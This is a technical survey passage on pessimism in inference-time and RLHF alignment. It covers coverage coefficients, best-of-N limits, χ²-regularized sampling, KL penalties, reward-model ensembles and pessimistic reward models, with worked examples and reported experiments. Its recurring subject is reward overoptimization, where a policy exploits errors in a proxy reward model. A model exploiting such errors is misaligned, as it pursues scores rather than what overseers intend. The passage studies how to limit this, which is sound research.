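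*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage by C∞, the largest ratio of a policy's probability of taking an action to that action's share of the data. A policy that always takes the best action has a C∞ of 10 if that action makes up a tenth of the data. With n data points, choosing the action with the highest lower bound loses at most about √(C∞/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 100,000, this bound is 0.01 if the best action appears 10,000 times and 0.1 if it appears 100 times. When C∞ is at least 2, no method has a better worst case, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

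Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data instead can fail even when the data cover the best action well. In their illustration, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each alternative gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If an alternative appears once in the data and happens to give 1, it has the highest average. They prove that for any dataset size from 500 up, there are problems in which this rule's reward falls almost 0.3 short of the best action's, even though the best action accounts for at least 91% of the data.

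The right amount of caution also depends on coverage. If the best action makes up more than half of the data, taking the most frequent action gives a loss that shrinks exponentially with n. A lower-bound rule can match that rate only with a very large penalty, which does badly when the best action is rarer. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting is optimal both at C∞ = 1.5 and at C∞ = 6. This conflict disappears in their analysis of problems with two or more contexts, where contexts correspond to prompts. But that bound includes a term equal to the number of contexts divided by n, so it gives no useful guarantee if every prompt appears only once.

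### Worst-case analysis does not favor pessimism by itself

These results judge a method by how well the data cover the best action. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, drop that condition. They consider k actions with true average rewards between 0 and 1, where action i has nᵢ noisy observations with mean mᵢ. The rule takes the action with the highest value of

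mᵢ + α/√nᵢ

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 selects the highest mean. Write n_min for the number of observations of the least observed action. The theorem holds for every α between −b and b, where b = √(2 log(k/δ)) and δ solves δ = √(32 log(k/δ)/n_min). For all of these rules, the worst-case expected loss is at most

12 · √(log(k/δ)/n_min)

No method can have a worst case below a constant times 1/√n_min, so pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all optimal in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

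A pessimistic rule does worst when the best action has few observations, and an optimistic rule does worst when a bad action has few. Their worst-case losses are of the same order. Rashidinejad and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they consider only problems in which the data cover the best action to a given degree.

Which bad case is more common then matters a great deal. Xiao and colleagues suppose that m of the k actions, picked at random, have plenty of observations and the others have one each. The upper bound on the loss is then lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one with probability at least

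1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

This is 50% with two actions and 99.6% with ten actions, five of them well observed. The calculation compares bounds rather than actual losses, but their simulations show the same trend.

The random selection is a strong assumption for language models, since the reference policy largely determines which answers the data cover. If the policy usually gives decent answers, the data cover decent answers well, and a pessimistic rule can choose one of them. But if the policy nearly always fails at a task, the data cover mostly failures. A pessimistic rule then tends to pick the failure that the data cover best, and an optimistic rule would probably do better.

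Xiao and colleagues also prove that no method is close to the best on every problem. For any method, there is a problem on which it loses more than another method with the same worst-case guarantee, and the ratio of their losses has no upper limit. They then justify pessimism with a different criterion, which divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when we already know which action is best. The pessimistic rule is nearly optimal by this measure, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. Adopting this criterion means accepting large losses where the best action has little data in exchange for small losses where it has plenty.

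### The coverage coefficient and the loss no method avoids

For language models, the most complete account is the one by Huang and colleagues in 2025. They fix a prompt x and measure the reward model's error on answers from the reference policy:

ε² = E[(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²], with y from π_ref

They then choose a comparison policy π_c, which can be any policy one would like to match, and define its coverage coefficient:

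C = E[π_c(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], with y from π_c

Suppose π_c draws only from one group of answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy. If the reference policy produces that group with probability p, then C = 1/p. A coefficient of 25 means one in 25 of the reference policy's answers belongs to the group. C can be much smaller than C∞, because C is the average ratio under π_c and C∞ is the largest ratio.

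Their lower bound applies to any method that samples from the reference policy and scores the samples with the reward model. For any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the comparison policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

Suppose the reference policy's answers fall into 25 equally likely groups, and the reward model scores every answer 0.5. The true reward is 0.6 for answers in one group and 0.5 for the rest. The reward model is therefore wrong by 0.1 on 4% of answers, so ε = √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.02. A policy that always draws from the good group gets an average reward of 0.6. But the scores are the same for all 25 groups, and however a method divides its choices, at least one group gets 4% of them or less. If that is the good group, the method's average reward is at most 0.504. The shortfall is then at least 0.096, close to √(C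 · ε²) = 0.1.

With 2,500 groups, the same ε of 0.02 allows an error of 1, the whole range of the reward, in one of them. So a reward model can look accurate on average but be completely wrong about a rare kind of answer. No choice of λ, β or γ recovers this loss. It shrinks only if the reward model improves or the reference policy produces the good answers more often.

### Where best-of-N falls short of the limit

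Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough N, its shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

As N grows, the term with C falls, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison policy's, but the error term, which represents the harm from overoptimization, rises. If we ignore the logarithm, ε = 0.02 and C = 25 give a best N of about 116, where both terms are about 0.22. At N = 2,500, the error term reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

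With the best N, the best-of-N bound on the loss is of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), while the limit is of order √(C · ε²). The difference matters more as reward models improve. Reducing ε from 0.02 to 0.002 divides the limit by 10 but the best-of-N bound by only 4.6. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N itself has this weakness, because for every N there are cases with good coverage in which the loss is of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms.

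Best-of-N comes close to the limit when C∞ is about as small as C. This happens when answers are either right or wrong and the comparison policy draws only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. Both coefficients then equal 1/p.

### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

In best-of-N, the single number N determines both how many answers the search covers and how hard it optimizes the reward model. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It approximates the policy that maximizes

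E[r̂(x, y)] − γ · D(π ‖ π_ref), where D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²]

The average in D runs over answers from π_ref. D is the χ² divergence, and it equals (C_π − 1)/2, where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π itself. The penalty therefore charges a policy directly for choosing answers with poor coverage. (Huang and colleagues write its weight as β.) The ideal solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − t)/γ)

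with the threshold t set so that the probabilities add up to 1. To sample from this policy, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the t at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − t)/γ) over the N answers is 1.
3. Draw N new answers and go through them one by one. Accept an answer with probability (r̂ − t)/(R − t), where R is the highest possible reward, and reject it if its score is below t.
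4. Return the first accepted answer. If all N fail, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Suppose 90% of the reference policy's answers score 0.5, the other 10% score 0.9, and R = 1. With γ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.44. The algorithm accepts a 0.5 answer with probability 11% and a 0.9 answer with probability 82%, so 46% of the answers it returns score 0.9. With γ = 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the algorithm returns only 0.9 answers. With γ = 1, 14% of the returned answers score 0.9, slightly more than the 10% under the reference policy.

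A smaller γ also makes acceptance rarer, so N must be at least about R/γ times a logarithmic factor. Beyond that point, more samples can't push performance below the guarantee for that γ, though performance that starts above the guarantee may still decline as N grows.

### Bias, overoptimization and the best γ

With enough samples, the shortfall against any comparison policy is at most, up to a constant factor,

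√(C · ε²) + γC + ε²/γ

All three terms follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the reward model's average error, which is at most √(C_π · ε²) under any policy π. The model can therefore underrate the comparison policy by up to √(C · ε²). The bias from pessimism arises because the objective also penalizes that policy by up to γC/2, even though the penalty may be unwarranted.

The reward model can likewise overrate the algorithm's own policy by up to √(C_π · ε²), but the objective already subtracts a penalty of about γC_π/2 for that policy. The overestimate can exceed this penalty by at most about ε²/(2γ), which occurs when C_π = ε²/γ². This excess is the harm from overoptimization that the penalty does not prevent.

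Raising γ increases the bias and reduces the harm. The derivative of γC + ε²/γ with respect to γ is C − ε²/γ², which is zero at

γ = ε/√C

At the best γ, both terms equal √(C · ε²), so the bound matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant. For ε = 0.02 and C = 25, the best γ is 0.004.

| γ | Bias, γC | Overoptimization, ε²/γ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
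| 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

If γ is off by a factor of two in either direction, the sum rises by a quarter. If γ is ten times too large, the bias rises to 1. A better γ would have prevented this increase, which is the loss from too much pessimism.

If the good solution is a hundred times rarer, so that C = 2,500, the best γ falls to 0.0004 and both terms rise to 1. The bound is then useless for rewards between 0 and 1, because no policy can fall short by more than 1. The lower bound for this C is 0.25, so in the worst case even the best method loses at least a quarter of the reward range.

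Keeping γ at 0.004 leaves the overoptimization term at 0.1, because that term doesn't depend on C, but the bias term becomes 10. The algorithm is as well protected against overrated answers as before and still competes with common solutions, but it isn't guaranteed to match the rare one. It may still find that solution if the reward model happens to score it correctly.

The developer usually knows neither ε nor C for a given prompt. Setting γ = ε doesn't require knowing C, but for C = 25 it raises the bias term from 0.1 to 0.5.

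### How the algorithm did in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with four reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (7 billion). The tasks were GSM8K, the math and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), and MATH, which has harder math problems. For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference policy, the small language model Phi-3-Mini, with N = 8,192.

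| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.71 ± 4.76 | 14.29 ± 5.24 | 24.48 ± 5.55 | 21.12 ± 5.58 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.41 ± 3.84 | 18.36 ± 4.02 | 41.47 ± 4.30 | 26.72 ± 3.98 |
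| MATH, best-of-N | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |

Pessimism has the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the error ranges overlap in all except one, GSM8K with OASST. In that comparison, best-of-N made the model worse, while pessimism's lift of 0.87 ± 0.94 is hard to tell from zero. Sampling a single answer without a reward model would therefore have done about as well as pessimism. With ArmoRM on the same task, best-of-N is slightly ahead, at 13.12 against 12.44.

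The comparison also favors pessimism, because the pessimistic method's results use the γ that turned out best, while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 samples, even where a smaller N would have been better. Sriraman and Block (2026) report in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the χ² method in practice, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. Yu and colleagues consider the χ² method too conservative, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) looks for a middle course between optimism and pessimism.

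Answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and in theory a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal for such tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that this explains the small differences. They expect a larger advantage where quality comes in degrees, for example when a grader checks the whole proof as well as the final answer, but these experiments did not test that.

### The ranking changes if the goal is win rate

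Everything so far measures loss in average true reward. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the better goal, because human raters compare answers and never see a numerical r*. They define win rate as the probability that the chosen answer beats a random answer from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with r* about which of two answers from the reference policy is better.

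Measured by win rate, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it does poorly on average reward involve a few improbable answers with very large rewards, and such answers hardly affect a win rate. The χ² method can be worse on win rate than a simpler alternative by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best γ.

The simpler alternative is to draw N answers, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of those at random. M sets the degree of caution, and performance does not get worse as N grows.

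Coverage still limits the guarantees for all of these methods. Suppose the comparison policy draws from a group that makes up one in 25 reference answers. With M = 25, the top-1/M method falls short of that policy by at most about 25 times the rate of pairwise disagreement, plus 1/N, up to a constant. If the reward model gets 1% of pairs wrong, the disagreement term is 0.25. If the group were a hundred times rarer, the same guarantee would require a disagreement rate a hundred times lower.

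### Why a KL penalty can miss the limit

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a well-chosen β sometimes can't replace γ, although the KL and χ² penalties both keep the policy near the reference.

KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, much more slowly than the possible reward error. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy produces once in 100 tries has a KL divergence of 4.6. If the reference policy produces the answer once in 10,000 tries, the divergence only doubles, to 9.2. But C rises from 100 to 10,000, so the reward error that can go undetected, √(C · ε²), becomes ten times as large. The χ² penalty grows in proportion to C, so it keeps up with this error.

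With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight β of 0.1, the χ² penalty lets the policy multiply an answer's probability by at most 11, while the KL penalty allows a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This larger factor also means that the number of samples needed to imitate the KL policy by rejection sampling can grow exponentially in 1/β.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers and n preference comparisons. Here are their probabilities and rewards for n = 1,000:

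| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Reward under the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is about a 14% chance that none of the 1,000 comparisons includes a₁ or a₂. The true rewards and the wrong model then fit the data equally well, so training may settle on the wrong model. The sensible choice is a₀, which has a coverage coefficient of 2. The next table gives the loss in true reward compared with always choosing a₀, calculated from the formulas for the two ideal policies.

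| Weight of the penalty (β or γ) | Loss with KL | Loss with χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.062 | 0.001 |

At small β, the KL policy puts nearly all its probability on a₂, which is worthless. At large β, it stays too close to the reference policy and gives a₃ too often. The best value in between, β ≈ 0.145, loses 0.03, so a carefully chosen β still works reasonably well here. The 2024 paper extends this to a larger example in which every β fails, because any β large enough to prevent overoptimization causes too much bias.

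The same paper turns the χ² penalty into a training method by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π_ref, and the new method adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. Its bound on the loss relative to a comparison policy then depends on that policy's own C, whereas the bound for DPO depends on the worst C among all the policies that training could produce. The new bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model and is about 7 for a range of 1 but 22,000 for a range of 5.

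In the four-answer example, the χ² penalty avoids nearly all of the loss relative to a₀, but a₁ is worth 0.5 more than a₀. No penalty can recover that 0.5, because a₁ has a coverage coefficient of 2,000 and appears in none of the comparisons.

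## What a KL penalty adds to the cost

Developers who train a policy on a pessimistic score usually keep a KL penalty too. The pessimistic score is low for answers the proxies disagree about, and the KL penalty keeps the probability low for answers the reference policy seldom produces. These tend to be the same answers, because the preference data often come from the reference policy or a similar model, and proxies disagree most where they had little data.

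### How the two penalties add up

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(score/β). With the variance penalty as the score, the odds of answer B against answer A are

π(B)/π(A) = [π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] · exp([m_B − m_A − λ(s_B² − s_A²)]/β)

where m is an answer's mean score and s² its variance across proxies. B is as likely as A when this ratio equals 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the difference in means gives the lead that B needs:

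required lead = β · ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + λ · (s_B² − s_A²)

The first term comes from the KL penalty and depends only on how rare B is compared with A. The second comes from the variance penalty and depends only on how much more the rewards vary across proxies for B than for A. Neither term shrinks when the other grows, even if the same lack of data raises both.

In the earlier example, A, B and C have true rewards of 1.0, 1.7 and 0.2. Here they stand for three kinds of answer, because any single long text has a tiny probability. If the reference policy produces A 90% of the time and B and C 5% of the time each, and β is 0.5, then the KL part of B's required lead over A is 0.5 · ln 18, or 1.45. With λ = 1, the variance part is 0.28, so B needs a lead of 1.72 but has only 0.70.

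Missing the required lead doesn't eliminate B, as it would in best-of-N. It leaves B less likely than A:

| Score used in training | A | B | C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.995 |
| Mean | 67.6% | 15.2% | 17.2% | 0.969 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 87.9% | 11.4% | 0.7% | 1.074 |
| Minimum rule | 94.6% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 1.022 |
| True reward | 80.9% | 18.2% | 0.9% | 1.120 |

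Training on the mean makes the policy slightly worse than the reference, because C gains more probability than B does. The variance penalty nearly removes C and lowers B's probability by about four percentage points. The minimum rule makes B rarer than it was before training.

The last row shows how much of the loss comes from the KL penalty. Even a policy trained on the true reward answers with B only 18% of the time and earns 1.120, whereas always answering with B would earn 1.7. The variance penalty with λ = 1 earns 0.626 less than always answering with B. The KL penalty causes 0.580 of this shortfall, which would remain even with perfect scores. A developer who compared different values of λ at this β would be trying to reduce the other 0.046.

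Whether a weaker KL penalty helps depends on the score. The next table gives the expected true reward for other values of β.

| β | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 1 | Minimum rule | True reward as the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 1.039 | 1.014 | 1.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.969 | 1.074 | 1.022 | 1.120 |
| 0.25 | 0.906 | 1.162 | 1.023 | 1.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.733 | 1.556 | 1.014 | 1.689 |

With the mean, a lower β lets the policy choose C more often, which lowers true performance. The variance penalty with λ = 1 happens to rank the three answers correctly, so a lower β recovers most of the loss. With the minimum, β hardly matters, because the rule ranks highest the answer that the reference policy already gives nine times out of ten. A KL weight that works well for an ordinary proxy can therefore be far too large for a good pessimistic one.

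### Setting both weights with one number

The required lead has two free weights, and Hahami and colleagues show how one number could set both. In the adversary expression introduced earlier, they set the price τ equal to the KL weight, which gives the effective reward

r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average runs over the proxies. To derive it, let the adversary choose weights q on the proxies to minimize E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ equal weights). The best choice is proportional to exp(−r/β). For C at β = 0.5, it puts 99% of the weight on the two proxies with scores of 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average score is then 0.16 and the price is 0.44, so r̃ is 0.60.

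r̃ is close to the mean score when β is very large and close to the lowest score when β is very small. For normally distributed scores, r̃ = m − s²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

Training on proxy i alone would give each answer a weight of π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β). Training on the mean score gives it the geometric mean of those weights across proxies, and training on r̃ gives it their harmonic mean, which is closer to the smallest weight. A single proxy that scores an answer low can therefore keep its probability low.

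C's scores are far from normally distributed, because three proxies score it near 3 and two score it near 0. At β = 0.5 the variance formula gives C a score of 0.02, below its lowest proxy score of 0.1, although the exact value is 0.60. The variance formula keeps only the first two terms of a series. Adding the third term changes the score to −0.58, and adding the fourth changes it to 1.25, both further from the exact value. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same problem with ten proxies, eight of which score a suspect answer highly. They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the higher terms well, and because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small.

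The excess pessimism happens to help in this example because C is a bad answer. The policy's expected true reward is 1.074, compared with 1.059 under the exact formula. If the two dissenting proxies had been wrong about C, the excess would have suppressed a good answer. The size of the excess also depends on how the variance is calculated. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by k − 1, whereas the variances here use k. For five proxies, dividing by k − 1 raises every variance by a quarter and lowers C's score to −0.41.

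Tying λ to β has a more serious consequence for B. Its required lead becomes

β · ln 18 + 0.276/(2β)

A smaller β weakens the KL penalty but strengthens the variance penalty. The table compares this with a λ that stays at 1.

| β | KL part | Variance part, λ = 1/(2β) | Required lead, λ = 1/(2β) | Required lead, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.76 | 2.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 0.57 |
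| 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.28 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 2.89 | 0.14 | 3.03 | 3.17 |

When λ is tied to β, B needs a lead of at least about 1.26 to become as likely as A. Its lead is 0.70, so no choice of β makes them equally likely. In general, the smallest required lead is √(2 · Δs² · ln(odds)), where Δs² is the difference in variance and odds is the odds of A over B under the reference policy. With λ fixed at 1, B overtakes A once β drops below about 0.15.

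The mathematics doesn't require uncertainty to lower a score. The pessimism comes entirely from the decision to guard against an adversary. The same paper derives an optimistic version, +β · log E[exp(r/β)], by treating the reward as unknown and averaging over it without an adversary. For normal scores this equals m + s²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the score.

Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. The two weights need not be equal, so a developer can set the adversary's weight to cβ and choose c separately from β. The variance weight is then 1/(2cβ).

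### The 2023 experiments with ensembles

The main early evidence on using both penalties comes from Coste and colleagues, whose settings were far from this tie. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The policy answered each of 46,000 prompts twice, and the gold model labeled the better answer. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data in different orders, with different random starting values in the scoring layer. The trained proxies predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out labels correctly.

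In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over an average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or a variance penalty did not.

The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in many small updates. Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules still overoptimized, though less than the mean or a single proxy. A KL weight of 0.01 stopped their overoptimization with no notable reduction in the final gold score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance.

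The required-lead formula suggests that the combination lost less true performance because the ensemble replaced a large penalty on every rare answer with a smaller one on answers its members disagreed about. For an answer 18 times rarer than its rival, a KL weight of 0.2 requires a lead of 0.58, and a weight of 0.01 requires 0.03. At the lower weight, adding a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 raises B's required lead to only 0.17, if the scores are on the same scale as in the example.

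Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in their main results and found that most reasonable values worked about equally well. At β = 0.01, the formula λ = 1/(2β) would give 50, a hundred times as much, and B's score would fall to −12.3. The exact effective reward at that β stays within 0.02 of the lowest of five proxy scores, so it is practically the minimum rule, which did about as well as the variance penalty in their experiments. The 2023 results therefore count against the variance formula with tied weights, but not against the exact formula. To get λ = 0.5 at β = 0.01, a developer would set c to 100.

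With noisy labels, disagreement among the proxies grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized their mean, but by only about 20% with a λ as small as 0.1. The ensembles' gold scores also stayed close to their best in runs of 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, with a KL weight of 0.01.

Much of the benefit came from having several proxies, whether or not the rule was pessimistic. The table covers runs with 25% label noise and gives the share of prompts on which a policy trained or selected with an ensemble beat one that used a single proxy, as scored by the gold model. The standard deviation across the five single proxies is at most 1.4 points in best-of-N and 3 to 4 points in PPO.

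| Method and proxy size | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N, 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-N, 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging accounts for nearly all of the gain in best-of-N with the two larger proxies, but in PPO the penalty adds seven or eight points. In the main PPO comparison, each method used the KL weight that gave it the best final gold score. A developer without a gold model can't choose the weight that way.

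A benchmark in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) was less favorable to ensembles. Every run trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty. The benchmark recorded the highest gold score each method reached, measured as an improvement over the starting model.

| Method | Highest gold score |
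|---|---|
| Single proxy, PPO | 1.20 |
| Single proxy, GRPO | 1.27 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

GRPO is related to PPO and compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The variance penalty did slightly better than the plain mean, but both ensembles did worse than a single proxy. Recording the peak score favors methods that decline afterward, since a developer would have to know when to stop training to reach that peak in practice. It also leaves out the protection that Coste and colleagues saw at the end of training.

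The last two rows of the table show how much the form of pessimism can matter, even when both methods allow for the same amount of error in the proxy. The worst-case method maximizes the lowest reward the policy could receive. The regret method minimizes the largest gap in reward between the policy and the best policy under the same possible rewards. Suppose two answers have proxy scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and the errors may add up to 1. The worst-case method gives each answer 50%, regardless of which has the higher proxy score, and the regret method gives them 60% and 40%. Wang and colleagues prove that when the proxy ranks the answers correctly, the regret method's true reward is never lower than the worst-case method's.

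Their best version still measures KL, but as a gauge of how far to trust the proxy. For any c > 0, the proxy's average error under the policy is at most

[KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E[exp(c · error)]]/c

where the average inside the logarithm runs over reference answers. That term stays fixed during training, so the possible error grows with KL. The method therefore allows for more error as the policy moves away from the reference, without charging the policy for moving.

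### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, go further and argue that a sufficiently pessimistic reward model needs no KL penalty. Their method, PET, uses one reward model instead of an ensemble. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Draw 64 answers to a prompt and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
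2. Draw another answer from the reference policy.
3. Adjust the reward model so that the selected answer's score falls relative to the reference answer's, while the model still predicts the human preferences in the data.

The training objective is

minimize E[r(x, y_best)] − E[r(x, y_ref)] + 10 · (prediction loss on the preference data)

The first two terms lower the scores of the answers that best-of-64 selects. The last term stops the reward model from also lowering the scores of answers that the data support, because doing so would make its predictions worse. The last term has a weight of 10 in these experiments, and a smaller weight would make the model more pessimistic.

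Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for both the policy and the reward model. They ran PPO on the pessimistic and the ordinary reward model, each with a KL weight of 0.05 and without a KL penalty. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged each summary against one written by a person.

| Reward model | KL weight | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference policy |
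|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0 | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Pessimistic | 0.05 | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 40.2% | 9.2 |

Removing the KL penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but improved the win rate by 4.8 points with the pessimistic one. In the toy example, a lower β likewise hurt the mean and helped the variance penalty that ranked the answers correctly. With the KL penalty in place, switching from the ordinary to the pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate by 4.2 points. Each form of caution therefore worked better alone than combined with the other.

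The policy that scored 40.8% had moved far from the reference, to a KL divergence of 114. A KL weight of 0.05 would subtract 5.7 points of reward at that distance, so the penalized run was unlikely to end up there. Perhaps the most useful finding in the paper is that policies this far from the reference can be good, because developers often treat high KL as a sign of overoptimization.

The evidence that PET beats an ordinary KL penalty is weaker. Over two random seeds, win rates against human summaries averaged 41.4 ± 0.6% for PET without KL and 40.5 ± 0.3% for the ordinary reward model with it. PET's summaries won 57.2% of the judge's direct comparisons between the two. Against DPO, whose derivation includes a KL penalty, PET won only about 51%. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the model that had labeled the preference data also served as the true reward. PET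 averaged 96.1 ± 2.2% positive sentiment, compared with 92.0 ± 0.2% for PPO with KL and 95.0% for DPO.

These models were small, and an AI judged the summaries. Such a judge can share errors with a reward model, which matters more when a policy has moved so far from ordinary text. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N with their reward model can compete with any best-of-N policy that the preference data cover, and that adding a KL penalty to the training objective would loosen this guarantee. But the proof doesn't cover the PPO policy that did well. That policy reached a KL divergence of 114, whereas best-of-64 has a divergence of at most 3.2 from the policy it samples.

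Best-of-N itself also improved with the pessimistic reward model. At 64 samples, the win rate was 39.2% with the pessimistic model and 32.0% with the ordinary one. At 128 samples, the difference narrowed to 36.8% against 34.2%, and the ordinary model's win rate had not yet begun to decline.

### What the theory of combined penalties measures

Separate research has found that pessimism and KL regularization complement each other. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) analyze nearly the same policy as the one behind the required-lead formula, with probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp(pessimistic score/β). Their pessimism penalty for an answer shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times that answer appears in the data.

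Let K be the number of prompts, times the number of possible answers, times C∞, the coverage coefficient of the ideal policy. With n observations and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about

- K/(βn) if β is larger than √(K/n)
- √(K/n) if β is smaller

ignoring constants and logarithms. If K is 100 and n is a million, a small β gives a bound of 0.01 and β = 0.1 gives 0.001. Ji and colleagues prove that no method can have a better worst case by more than logarithmic factors, whatever the KL weight.

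*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that with pessimism, the faster rate holds when the data cover the ideal policy, even if they don't cover every other policy. Penalties with stronger curvature, such as χ², achieve the faster rate without pessimism. Pessimism also makes the bound depend much less strongly on β, which matters when β is small. The comparable bound for a method without pessimism contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reports the same kind of improvement for tasks with several steps.

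All of these results measure the loss on the regularized objective, E[r*] − β · KL, relative to the policy that is best by that objective. This loss is a poor guide to how much true reward the policy gives up because of the KL penalty itself. In the example with β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the loss is only 0.009, yet the policy gets 0.626 less true reward than always answering with B. The theory shows that pessimism is a good way to approach the KL-regularized optimum, but not whether that optimum is a good target.

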